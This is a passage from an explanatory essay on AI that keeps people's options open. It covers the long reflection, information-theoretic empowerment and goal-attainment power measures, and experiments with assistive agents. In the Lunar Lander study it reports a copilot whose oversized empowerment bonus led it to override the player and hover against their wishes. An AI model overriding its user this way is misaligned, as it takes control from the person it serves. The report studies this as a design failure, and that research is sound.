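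But the majority isn't always right. If people slowly lost their minds in any atmosphere except the one they are used to, most versions of you across all the atmospheres an AI could supply would go mad, and the sane one would look like the exception. The report therefore adds a presumption in favour of conditions close to those that humans are adapted to. This should work for air, but it helps much less with a new medium of communication or a much longer life, which have no close equivalent in the past.

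The people in the chain may not answer honestly either. The scheme has people in one possible future judge the AI's performance in others, to remove the reward for making people easily pleased. If they judge that it performed badly, the AI changes its plan and a different future happens. Christiano acknowledged that people who realized this might keep quiet about the AI's mistakes, because reporting the mistakes would mean that they themselves never existed.

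### The AI's first decisions

Another commenter thought that actual deliberation was worse in one way than hypothetical deliberation, however well people scored it. The AI has to start acting before anyone has deliberated for long, and its actions change the world people are deliberating in. An AI that follows a sealed, hypothetical deliberation can start with a poor guess about the result and correct it as its calculations improve, because the deliberation stays the same. With real people, the AI's early mistakes change the deliberation. If the AI spends its first year funding research into one kind of treatment and neglects another, Ana will be thinking about a different set of options from then on.

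Christiano had already called the choice between actual and hypothetical reflection the biggest difference between the approaches under discussion. His reply to the commenter mostly argued that an AI doesn't need a faithful copy of a person to predict them, since people already make reasonable predictions about one another with far less computing power than a copy would take. That reduces the computing power needed for hypothetical reflection, but it doesn't separate real people from the AI that looks after them. The commenter did see an advantage in real deliberation, because it doesn't require anyone to define an imaginary process first. A stable period among real people could give them time to define one properly.

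### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. In their view, once people have reduced the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to an acceptable level, they should spend a long time working out what is valuable before they start rearranging the universe to suit their present values. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection*, Ord suggested that this "long reflection" might last centuries or more, and MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years.

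Waiting might sacrifice surprisingly little. In the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano guessed that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value, so even a million years would lose only 0.1%. Keeping the reflection healthy for that long is much harder. Because losses compound, preserving 90% of a society's value over ten thousand years would mean losing no more than about one part in 800 million each hour. Most of those judging the result would also be judging their descendants rather than their own later selves. Christiano worries less about this kind of change than about others, because today's values already come from many generations replacing one another. His own estimates of the time available were far shorter. He had imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps as long as a generation,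 and later doubted whether even that was realistic.

The proposal also faces the problem of early decisions on a larger scale. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have both argued that removing nearly all existential risk would require irreversible choices about issues such as world government, cognitive enhancement and space settlement, which people were supposed to settle during the reflection. The objection, as stated on the EA Forum, is that security trades off against keeping options open, so it makes little sense to treat them as two separate stages.

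A commenter in an online discussion of the idea raised a related problem. Suppose an AI keeps the peace while humanity reflects, and someone reasonably complains that they have less influence over the process just because they hate posting on Facebook. If the AI adjusts the rules whenever it hears a good argument like this, it is already deciding how reflection ought to go, and the process becomes "a stage performance of CEV [coherent extrapolated volition] with human actors". If it never adjusts them, people who post a lot may end up deciding the future. The commenter concluded that any system able to block the harmful influences while letting the good ones through would know enough about human values to skip most of the reflection.

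That conclusion is a little too strong. Preventing murder and nuclear war takes much less knowledge than ranking every influence on public debate, and an AI could do the first while leaving the second to people. But the objection is right that there is no neutral way to handle those influences, because someone has to choose the rules of the debate before the debate can settle what the rules should be.

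MacAskill's more recent work puts less weight on a single protected period. His *Why viatopia is important* describes "viatopia" as a state of the world from which society can guide itself to nearly the best outcomes. One way to get there would be to put off major decisions step by step. For example, *Why viatopia is important* suggests that people could hold a global constitutional convention and extend it each time they discovered another question that needed more thought. They would not have to secure everything in advance, but the convention would still need rules about who takes part and how they vote.

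MacAskill also seems to think that a safe world with time to reflect could still go badly wrong. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, the research nonprofit where MacAskill works, one of its authors called the argument for leaving matters until later generally overstated.

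In an April 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI advisers, whose character a few companies now determine. When someone brings an ethical dilemma to an AI, he would prefer it to help them reflect on their values rather than work out what they most want at that moment, but he thinks it would be a mistake for it to promote a particular moral theory. He also suggested that developers might give AI systems the broad goal of a world where power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge, and people can reflect. He considers it an open empirical question whether such an AI would be safer than one that only follows instructions. If he is right that people will increasingly rely on AI advisers, AI will have influenced their deliberation for years before anyone sets out to protect it.

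### Whether people deliberate well without constraints

All these schemes assume that people will think reasonably well if someone keeps them safe and gives them time. Wei Dai suspects that human deliberation may have been safe only because of the limits people live under. He imagines someone who wants to alter their own mind to be 100% certain that God exists before thinking any further. Today they can't, so they go on thinking and may eventually realize that total certainty was a bad idea. He also describes a real person in his community who resolved to follow a newly discovered theory of decision-making from then on, and was later glad they had been unable to commit themselves to it.

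An AI that supplied whatever people asked for would remove this protection. This is an especially awkward case of the problem of power before wisdom, because the person destroys their own ability to correct the mistake. Christiano's scoring may not catch this, since the believer would judge that their newly certain self had lost nothing. In a year-by-year chain, the believer of 2028 would happily choose the certain believer of 2029 as the next judge.

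Wei Dai has a similar concern about whole societies. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he asked whether deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that had them conquered others, or because others adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. People also use beliefs to signal things about themselves, much as they use clothes, so without outside pressure a society's standards could drift like fashions. He also pointed out that people often argue to gain status and allies, and wondered what would motivate them once AI systems did their competing for them.

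Christiano had already written that competition acts as a check on deliberation and that he found losing that check scary, though he favoured the change on balance. But he saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and noted that violence and insecure property played an essential part in many cases where things had got much worse. Wei Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but he pointed to what he saw as a severe recent decline in public debate and asked what would bring people back to their senses.

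They also compared guesses about how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose through poor deliberation. Wei Dai put it at well over 50%. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, though competition might halve that loss, and another 10% to harder mistakes that competition mostly wouldn't prevent. Neither had much to base a number on. Even with his lower figures, Christiano rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment.

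Christiano worried most about mistakes that people make permanent. He was inclined to support "paternalistic" restrictions on some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Such a restriction would stop Wei Dai's believer, but it conflicts with the first part of Christiano's policy, which is to let people deliberate however they want. Whether it fits the second part, which is to maximize option value, depends on how options are counted. The AI needs some way to compare the one option the believer loses today with the many the restriction preserves for them later.

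## Measuring how much a person can bring about

An AI that tries to keep people's options open has to compare options, because most actions it could take would open some and close others. Researchers have proposed several measures of how much a person can bring about, none of which requires the AI to know what the person wants.

### Empowerment

The oldest of these measures comes from research on animals and robots. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity that any creature could use to decide which situations to prefer. A bacterium is better off with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and in each case the creature can do more things. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having more legal moves usually helps. But counting actions isn't enough, because several actions may lead to the same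 result and one action may lead to different results.

Klyubin and his co-authors therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The person's actions are the message sent, and the later state of the world is the message received. If someone who saw only the later state could work out exactly what the person had done, the person had a lot of control over it. If the later state gave no clue, the person had none. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

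ℰ = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

- *A* is the person's action, or a sequence of *n* actions, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each one.
- *S* is the state *n* steps later.
- *H*(*S*) is the entropy of that state, −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*), which measures how uncertain it is.
- *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action.
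- *I*(*A*; *S*), the difference between them, is the mutual information between action and state.

The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, so it measures the most influence the person could have, regardless of how they actually behave. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action has one certain result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different states the person can reach.

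*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a person facing four doors that a robot operates. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to guess their goal might open door B by mistake. Door A is too small for them, and door D leads to the same place as C. While all the doors are shut, the person can be in only one place, so their empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Opening B and C lets them reach two more places, which raises their empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A or D as well would add nothing. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment can therefore open B and C without guessing which one they want.

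Unreliable results lower the figure. A switch that always produces whichever of two outcomes its user chooses gives the user 1 bit. If it produces the wrong outcome 10% of the time, it gives about 0.53 bits, and at 50% it gives none.

The formula doesn't specify how many steps ahead to look. On a large open grid, someone who can step in four directions or stay put can reach 5 squares in one step, which is 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences of moves, but these lead to only 13 different squares, or 3.70 bits.

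It also leaves open which states count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is a different action from turning it with the right. The same page is showing afterwards, but the reader has felt and seen a different hand move. They count only differences that the creature itself can perceive. Their paper *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes the measure as quantifying "the options available and visible to the organism".

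An AI that calculates a person's empowerment has to decide for itself which results count as different. Du and colleagues count doors C and D as one result because both lead to the same place. If the robot also recorded which corridor the person had walked down, D would count separately and raise the total to 2 bits.

### Effective empowerment

Nobody uses their actions in whatever way would carry the most information, and the maximum is hard to compute in a complicated environment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped it and measured the influence of the person's actual behaviour instead:

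ℰ(π_H, π_R) = 𝔼[ Σₜ γᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ) ]

Here the policies π_H and π_R give the probabilities with which the human and the robot choose each action in each state. The human takes action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ at time *t*, and *s*⁺ is a later state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later actions and sets how far ahead *s*⁺ lies. The lookahead stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 0.9 means looking about ten steps ahead on average. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen.

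Suppose the person in the doors example makes a single choice, so that discounting doesn't matter. If they are equally likely to go to B, go to C or stay where they are, their effective empowerment is 1.58 bits, the same as their empowerment. If they have a 90% chance of choosing C and a 10% chance of choosing B, their effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. If they are certain to choose C, it is 0, even though they get what they want.

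Effective empowerment is zero here by definition, because an action that anyone could have predicted carries no information. The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* therefore writes the predictable stretches of code, since the programmer would gain little effective empowerment from writing them. But effective empowerment is a misleading measure of one person's power when that person has already settled on what they want. It makes more sense as an average over people with different goals, some of whom want B and some C.

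Myers and colleagues analyse it in this way. They imagine that each person has a reward function *R*, which gives every state a value, and that these functions come from some distribution. People choose better actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost always choose the best action. Let *J* be the reward people obtain on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem states that, when γ is close enough to 1,

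√ℰ ≤ (β/*e*) × *J*

where *e* is about 2.718. In other words, *J* is at least (*e*/β) × √ℰ. A robot that increases effective empowerment raises a floor under people's average reward without knowing anyone's reward function.

The floor can be very low. With ℰ = 1, it is 0.27 when β = 10 and 0.027 when β = 100, so the guarantee is weakest for people who choose well. Raising the floor also doesn't necessarily raise the reward, which may already be far above it.

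One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the possible rewards are spread uniformly, so that no state is more likely to matter to people than any other. This ignores the wants that people have in common. It treats having enough to eat, which nearly everyone cares about, as no more likely to matter than which of two identical chairs a person sits on. Myers and colleagues note that a different distribution would require a correction in favour of the states that people are more likely to want. To make that correction, an AI would need to know something about what people want. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which uses effective empowerment to gauge AI agents' own abilities, relies on the same assumption when it links empowerment to expected reward.

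The other assumption is that people can reach every state from the starting point if the human and the robot act suitably. In the proof, this is the basis for the claim that where people end up in the long run does not depend on where they are now. That excludes anything irreversible, such as dying or missing a chance that comes only once. For example, if Ana refuses the treatment and dies, she can't go back and accept it, and if she accepts it, she may never get her old temperament back.

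Both assumptions are reasonable for a game that restarts every few minutes, but much less so for a human life. Even where they hold, the theorem is about averages. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and will then have fewer choices of holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to prevent the birth for that reason.

### Goal-attainment power

Neither version of empowerment mentions goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, reintroduces them, defining a goal as a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. Their AI has a list of goals a person might have and a model of how the person would act for each one, but it does not estimate which goal the person has.

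The AI begins by working out how capable the person is of attaining each goal *g* from the current state *s*:

- *C*_g(*s*) = 1 if the goal already holds.
- *C*_g(*s*) = 0 if events have come to an end without the person reaching it.
- Otherwise, *C*_g(*s*) is γ_h times the average of *C*_g over the states that might come next.

The discount factor γ_h lies between 0 and 1, so *C* is the chance of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. With γ_h = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a *C* of about 0.73. Goal-attainment power then combines all the goals:

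*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ_g *C*_g(*s*)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliability. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, compares this with a choice between two coin tosses that have four different possible outcomes between them. The person can pursue any of the four with a 50% chance of getting it. Each contributes 0.5², or 0.25, so the sum is 1 and the person has log₂(1), or 0 bits.

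Most of the formula follows from conditions that Heitzig and Potham impose. For example, adding a goal that the person can't reach must not change their power. Making an already likely goal more likely must increase their power, even if a less likely goal becomes less likely by the same amount. The logarithm comes from a condition that power should add up across situations that don't affect each other.

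These conditions do not fix ζ. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 for symmetry, so that full control and having no control over a lottery are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. Someone who can pick any one of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits. If a lottery instead gives each outcome a 25% chance whatever the person does, the person has −2 bits.

That is neat, but it gives no reason to think people would trade certainty for variety at this rate. With ζ = 2, one treatment that is certain to succeed counts as much as four different treatments that each have a 50% chance, and some patients would much rather have the four.

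### The same cases side by side

The table applies all three measures to a single choice, without discounting. Each place or outcome counts as one goal, and ζ is 2. All figures are in bits.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doors shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C open; the person uses all three places equally | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| The same, with D open as well | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
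| B and C open; the person goes to C 90% of the time and B 10% | 1.58 | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| B and C open; the person wants each place equally often but picks a wrong one 20% of the time | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes, each toss chosen equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A lottery with four outcomes that the person can't influence | 0 | 0 | −2 |

People's own mistakes lower only goal-attainment power. Someone who walks through the wrong door doesn't end up where they meant to be, but their action still determined where they ended up, so the information that passes from action to state is unchanged. In the coin-toss case, both versions of empowerment give 1 bit because the person determines which coin gets tossed.

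The gap can be much wider. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an interface that someone has rewired so that every goal yields the wrong outcome. If the labels on the doors were switched this way, the person's actions would still have three distinguishable results, so their empowerment would still be 1.58 bits, but their chance of attaining any goal would be zero. An AI could therefore give people a lot of empowerment, in the technical sense, without any of them ever getting what they wanted.

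Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the measures through what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove a chain of inequalities, using a slightly modified version of goal-attainment power:

floor set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

A person's minimum possible empowerment rises with their goal-attainment power. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal-attainment power, as the switched labels show. Even in simulations of random one-step environments that ruled out such tricks, the two scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. An AI would therefore often act differently for people depending on which measure it used.

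### Combining the power of different people

An AI that affects many people also has to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into an aggregate:

*P* = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ *I*_h)

Here *I*_h is the goal-attainment power of person *h*, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the aggregate favours people with little power. Each person adds a term to the sum, and *P* rises as the sum shrinks. With ξ = 2, someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds 1/4 and someone with 2 bits adds 1/16. A person's term shrinks towards zero as their power grows, but cannot go below zero.

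Suppose four people have 1 bit each, enough for one choice between two certain outcomes. Their terms add up to 1. If the AI takes away one person's only bit, that person's term alone becomes 1. The other three terms stay above zero however powerful those people become, so the sum is always greater than before, and no gain to the three can make up for the loss.

This protection fails if there are four other people instead of three. The original sum is then 1.25, and the AI can improve on it by taking one person's last bit and raising each of the other four above 2 bits. In general, a person's last bit is protected against gains to *k* others if *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper suggested ξ = 1, which protects it against gains to only one other person. To protect it against gains to the other eight billion people on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33. At that value,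 someone with 0.9 bits would add about ten times as much to the sum as someone with 1 bit, and the AI would spend nearly all its effort on whoever had the least power.

Strong protection for the worst off is a sensible aim for an AI that might otherwise trade away a minority's freedom, and Heitzig and Potham relate it to minimal individual rights. Oddly, though, every additional person with finite power adds to the sum and so lowers *P*. With ξ = 2, one person with 1 bit of power gives an aggregate of 2, while two such people give 1. Heitzig and Potham expect very large applications to raise questions of population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not exist. The effect of added people on *P* would matter immediately for an AI that could influence how many people are born.

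The measure combines different times in much the same way, so it can be applied to Wei Dai's believer, who wants to make their own certainty permanent. This calculation counts only what the believer can come to believe, sets ξ and another parameter for inequality over time to 1, and ignores discounting. If the believer is free to believe or disbelieve every year for ten years, each year adds 1/2 to the sum, for a total of 5. Adding an option of permanent certainty makes three options in the first year, which then adds only 1/3. But if the believer takes that option, they have only one option in each of the other nine years, so each adds 1, for a total of 9.33. A lower total is better, so on these numbers the measure favours withholding the option from someone who would use it.

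### Capabilities and the freedom to choose

Economists and philosophers were trying to measure freedom long before anyone proposed using AI to increase it. Heitzig and Potham took their inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. Sen argued that neither money nor satisfaction is the right measure of how well someone's life is going. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains the approach's two central terms. Functionings are "the various things a person may value doing or being", such as being well nourished or moving around freely. Capabilities are the functionings that a person can really achieve and is free to choose. For example, a bicycle gives someone the capability of getting to work only if they can ride it and the roads are passable.

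Goal-attainment power is based, like Sen's approach, on what a person can really achieve. It is more realistic than counting legal rights or possessions, because *C* depends on the person's circumstances and on how well they are likely to act. But it leaves out the part of Sen's approach that concerns value. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version, called the approach "evaluative and ethical from the start" and used it to defend freedoms without which a life would not be worthy of human dignity. Heitzig and Potham avoid listing such freedoms because the list would be hard to compile and an AI would need a deep understanding of what the items meant. Their measure treats the ability to bring about any condition on the AI's own list as equally important, whether the condition is freedom from hunger or a particular arrangement of the furniture.

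Researchers have also studied how to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. The simplest rule, which Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu analysed in 1990, is to count the options. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of this count, so it gives the same ranking. Objections to counting therefore apply to empowerment too. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) set out three such objections in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*.

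A person can have infinitely many options, so counting them doesn't always show who is freer. Someone who can travel anywhere within 20 kilometres seems freer than someone limited to 10, but both can reach infinitely many places. Du and colleagues found that counting distinct states becomes meaningless in continuous environments, so they measured how widely the final states were spread out instead.

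Counting also ignores variety. Ten walking routes to work are more options than one walking route and one cycling route, but arguably they offer less freedom. If an AI counts each route as a separate result, the ten walking routes get 3.32 bits and the walking and cycling pair gets 1 bit. If it records only that the person has arrived at work, both sets get 0. Neither answer seems right, and to get a better one from the empowerment formula, someone must first decide how different two results have to be to count as separate.

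The remaining objection is that some options are much better than others. A few good jobs may give someone more freedom than a long and varied list of terrible ones. Fayard and colleagues think that an option adds nothing if the person already has another that is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In their example, someone who can already walk to work gains nothing from the option of hopping there on one leg. They also disregard exact duplicates. The other options still have to be weighed, and they allow a range of positions between judging a set only by its best option and valuing all equally desirable alternatives.

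Judging a set of options only by its best member would defeat the purpose of process-based help. By that measure, an AI could withhold every option except the one it thought best for Ana without reducing her freedom. It would also have to know which option was best, which Ana hasn't decided yet. Some of the value of choice must therefore come from having alternatives, either because choosing matters in itself or because people don't yet know what they will want. The economist David Kreps's work on "preference for flexibility" concerns the second reason, which is also the usual argument for option value.

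### Whether trivial options should count

Suppose an AI can offer Ana the treatment as a pill in sixteen colours. With one colour, she has two options, to take it or refuse, and 1 bit of empowerment. With sixteen colours, she has seventeen options and 4.09 bits, if the AI treats each colour as a separate result. Adding a reversible trial dose to the single colour would give her three options and only 1.58 bits. An AI that maximized this number would offer her the colours first, although the trial dose would help her decide far more.

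Empowerment counts influence even when it is useless. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that a creature gains empowerment from being able to produce a flash it can see in the dark, whether or not the flash is useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer an interface with unlimited influence over things that are irrelevant to every possible goal. Twenty light switches that affect nothing else would give someone 20 bits of empowerment, compared with 1.58 bits for opening two doors.

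Goal-attainment power excludes the switches and the colours only if the list of goals does. If "take a blue pill" and fifteen similar entries are on the list, the colours count as before. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list distorts the measure when it divides some goals into many more variations than others, and that someone could exploit this. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But the AI's model of the world then determines what counts, and any model detailed enough to distinguish blue pills from red ones will count the colours again.

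One reason to count trivial options is that outsiders are poor judges of what is trivial. A patient might be allergic to one of the dyes, and Carlsmith's paperclip enthusiasts would care a lot about options that bore everyone else. A more cautious rule would discard only options that are worse in every respect, but it would keep all the colours, since the AI can't identify any respect in which one is worse than another. Merging the colours as duplicates would require judging that the difference doesn't matter.

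It seems better to give trivial options a little weight than to count them fully or ignore them. One way to do this, which Heitzig and Potham mention, is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it and update the weights as the AI learns more. With equal weights the AI would simply empower people, and as the weights concentrated on one goal it would become an ordinary assistant that pursues that goal.

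The weights would bring back some goal inference, which the measures were meant to avoid, but even quite rough weights could be useful. An AI can take into account that very few patients care about the colour of a pill, and that many would like to be able to reverse a treatment, without being able to predict what Ana will decide.

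## Experiments with assistants that increase human control

Several research groups have built assistants that try to increase a person's control, and usually compared them with assistants that infer the person's goals. Most of the people being helped were simulated, and the early experiments used methods that are now dated. The experiments still show how each kind of help goes wrong.

### Moving blocks out of someone's way

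In 2020, Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped on a grid by blocks too heavy for them to move. The person headed straight for a goal square whenever the way was clear. The assistant could move a block into an empty square next to it. It could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. One version of the assistant kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities each time the person acted. Another ignored goals and tried to increase the person's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

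The step counts in this table are averages over successful trials only.

| Assistant | Person in centre: success (steps) | Person in corner: success (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
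| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When the list was very long or lacked the right goal, goal inference failed about half the time if the person started in the centre. The empowerment assistant always succeeded from that starting point, but it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference did at its best.

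A goal-inferring assistant that was wrong or unsure about the goal sometimes failed by moving a block onto the goal square. The person walked up to the block and waited. Because the assistant learned only from the person's movements, it then got no evidence of its mistake, and both stayed there until time ran out. An empowerment assistant would have moved the block, since that gives the person one more square to stand on. Du and colleagues suggested that a goal-inferring assistant could switch to empowerment when it got stuck.

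A real person would point at the block or complain. The simulated person had no way to do this, so such mistakes probably last longer in the simulation than they would in reality. But an assistant that acts on a wrong guess can still suppress the behaviour that would have corrected the guess, and this is more worrying when the assistant is powerful.

Goal inference has also improved since 2020, so Du's grid no longer represents what it can do. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested a robot that infers what its user is trying to do, including in a scene unlike those it had been prepared for. Eleven of the 12 users preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering the robot entirely by hand. Wrong guesses are still a nuisance, as users complained that one of the other systems "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

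### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

Du and colleagues also tested their idea on 20 real people playing the video game Lunar Lander. The player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find very difficult. An AI copilot shared the controls and could override an input that it rated much worse than the best available one. It had data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the location of the flags.

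Each person played 50 games with each of two copilots, without knowing how they differed. Both copilots had learned from a reward for landing in the right place. One also received a small bonus for keeping the craft in states from which ten random simulated flights would end in widely scattered positions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a small empowerment bonus to an ordinary goal-directed assistant, not the effect of empowerment alone.

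The bonus clearly helped players land: they succeeded in 33% of games with it and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier when it had the bonus. The evidence that they felt more in control is weak. Their average scores for having enough control over the craft were 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for asking several questions. Some players' comments suggested that they had less control over the sideways thrusters but a steadier craft.

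The benefit also depended on the kind of error the pilot made. In tests with simulated pilots, one pilot chose a wrong action 30% of the time, and the bonus raised its success rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. Another kept repeating its previous action, and its success rate was about 38% with or without the bonus.

When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which the player didn't want. It did this because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't.

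### Cooking with a simulated partner

Simulating random futures works badly when there are too many to sample. In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced the simulations with two learned predictors. Both predict later states of the world from the current one, but only one also uses the action the person has just taken as input. The robot's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions for a later state that actually occurs.

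Suppose a person puts an onion in a pot, and soup is ready a little later. If the predictor that had the onion as an input gave this outcome a 50% chance and the other gave it 10%, the robot's reward is log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits. If both gave it 50%, the reward is zero, because the person's action made no difference. Through trial and error, the robot learns to bring about situations in which the person's actions affect what happens.

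On Du's grid with two blocks, this method eventually did about as well as the original one, though it learned more slowly. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, it did much better than the original, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

Myers and colleagues then tried it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in an awkwardly laid-out kitchen. A program that imitates human players stood in for the person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

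| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Du's method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method outperformed reward inference in all three kitchens, but reward inference was a weak baseline. It did slightly better than the random assistant in one kitchen and no better in the other two. The comparison with the random assistant is more informative, and the new method outperformed it by 21% to 40%.

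In one episode of Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the person's lead. An assistant whose only goal was to finish dishes would probably have filled the other pot first.

Goal-attainment power has had a much smaller trial. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase it in a small grid world where a locked door kept a simulated person from reaching some of the squares. In all five runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told to do any of these things. The test involved only one person, so it could not show how the measure handles conflicts between people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which develops the version for many people, leaves experiments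 to a companion paper.

### Writing only the predictable code

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language models in October 2025. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* starts from a common annoyance with coding assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it but then has to fix the part based on a wrong assumption.

Their training method decides where each suggestion should stop. It takes a complete program, chooses a random point in it, and uses a language model to calculate how likely the following text is, given everything before that point. It keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

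−log₂ *P*(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η

where a token is a word or part of a word and η (eta) is a threshold that the researchers choose. The assistant then learns to write that continuation and stop. It needs no ratings from users, and the language model that calculates the probabilities doesn't see the problem the program is meant to solve.

With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must be at least about 80% likely, while with η = 4 it need only be about 6% likely. Because the token probabilities multiply, even quite predictable text soon reaches the threshold. If every token is 95% likely, the assistant can write 4 tokens with η = 0.32 and 54 with η = 4. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in their simulations and 4 with real programmers, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. The programmers' assistant could therefore keep writing despite a good deal of uncertainty.

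In the simulations, a second language model played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. Each pair attempted 554 competition problems. With Google's Gemma 3 as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative way of training or limiting the same assistant. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the pair solved 28.2%, compared with 17.0% when the assistant was untrained and 9.7% when it was trained to write the next 20 tokens.

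The paper's main result is an average gain of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length continuations, roughly the increase from 9.7% to 28.2%. The gain over the untrained assistant is about 66%, which is still large but suggests that part of the 192% comes from how badly training on fixed-length continuations worked.

The simulations also give another reason to distrust immediate approval. The larger Llama programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and only 32% from the assistant trained with the threshold rule, but it solved 28% of problems with the trained assistant and 16% with the untrained one.

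Eighteen people took part in the human study. Each worked on one of two small Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid with lava in it. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used the same language model, but one lacked the special training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more than its rival. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the rival's 333, and people accepted 8.08% of them instead of 6.18%. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, 9.6 compared with 12.9. A smaller majority (61%) found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily have happened by chance.

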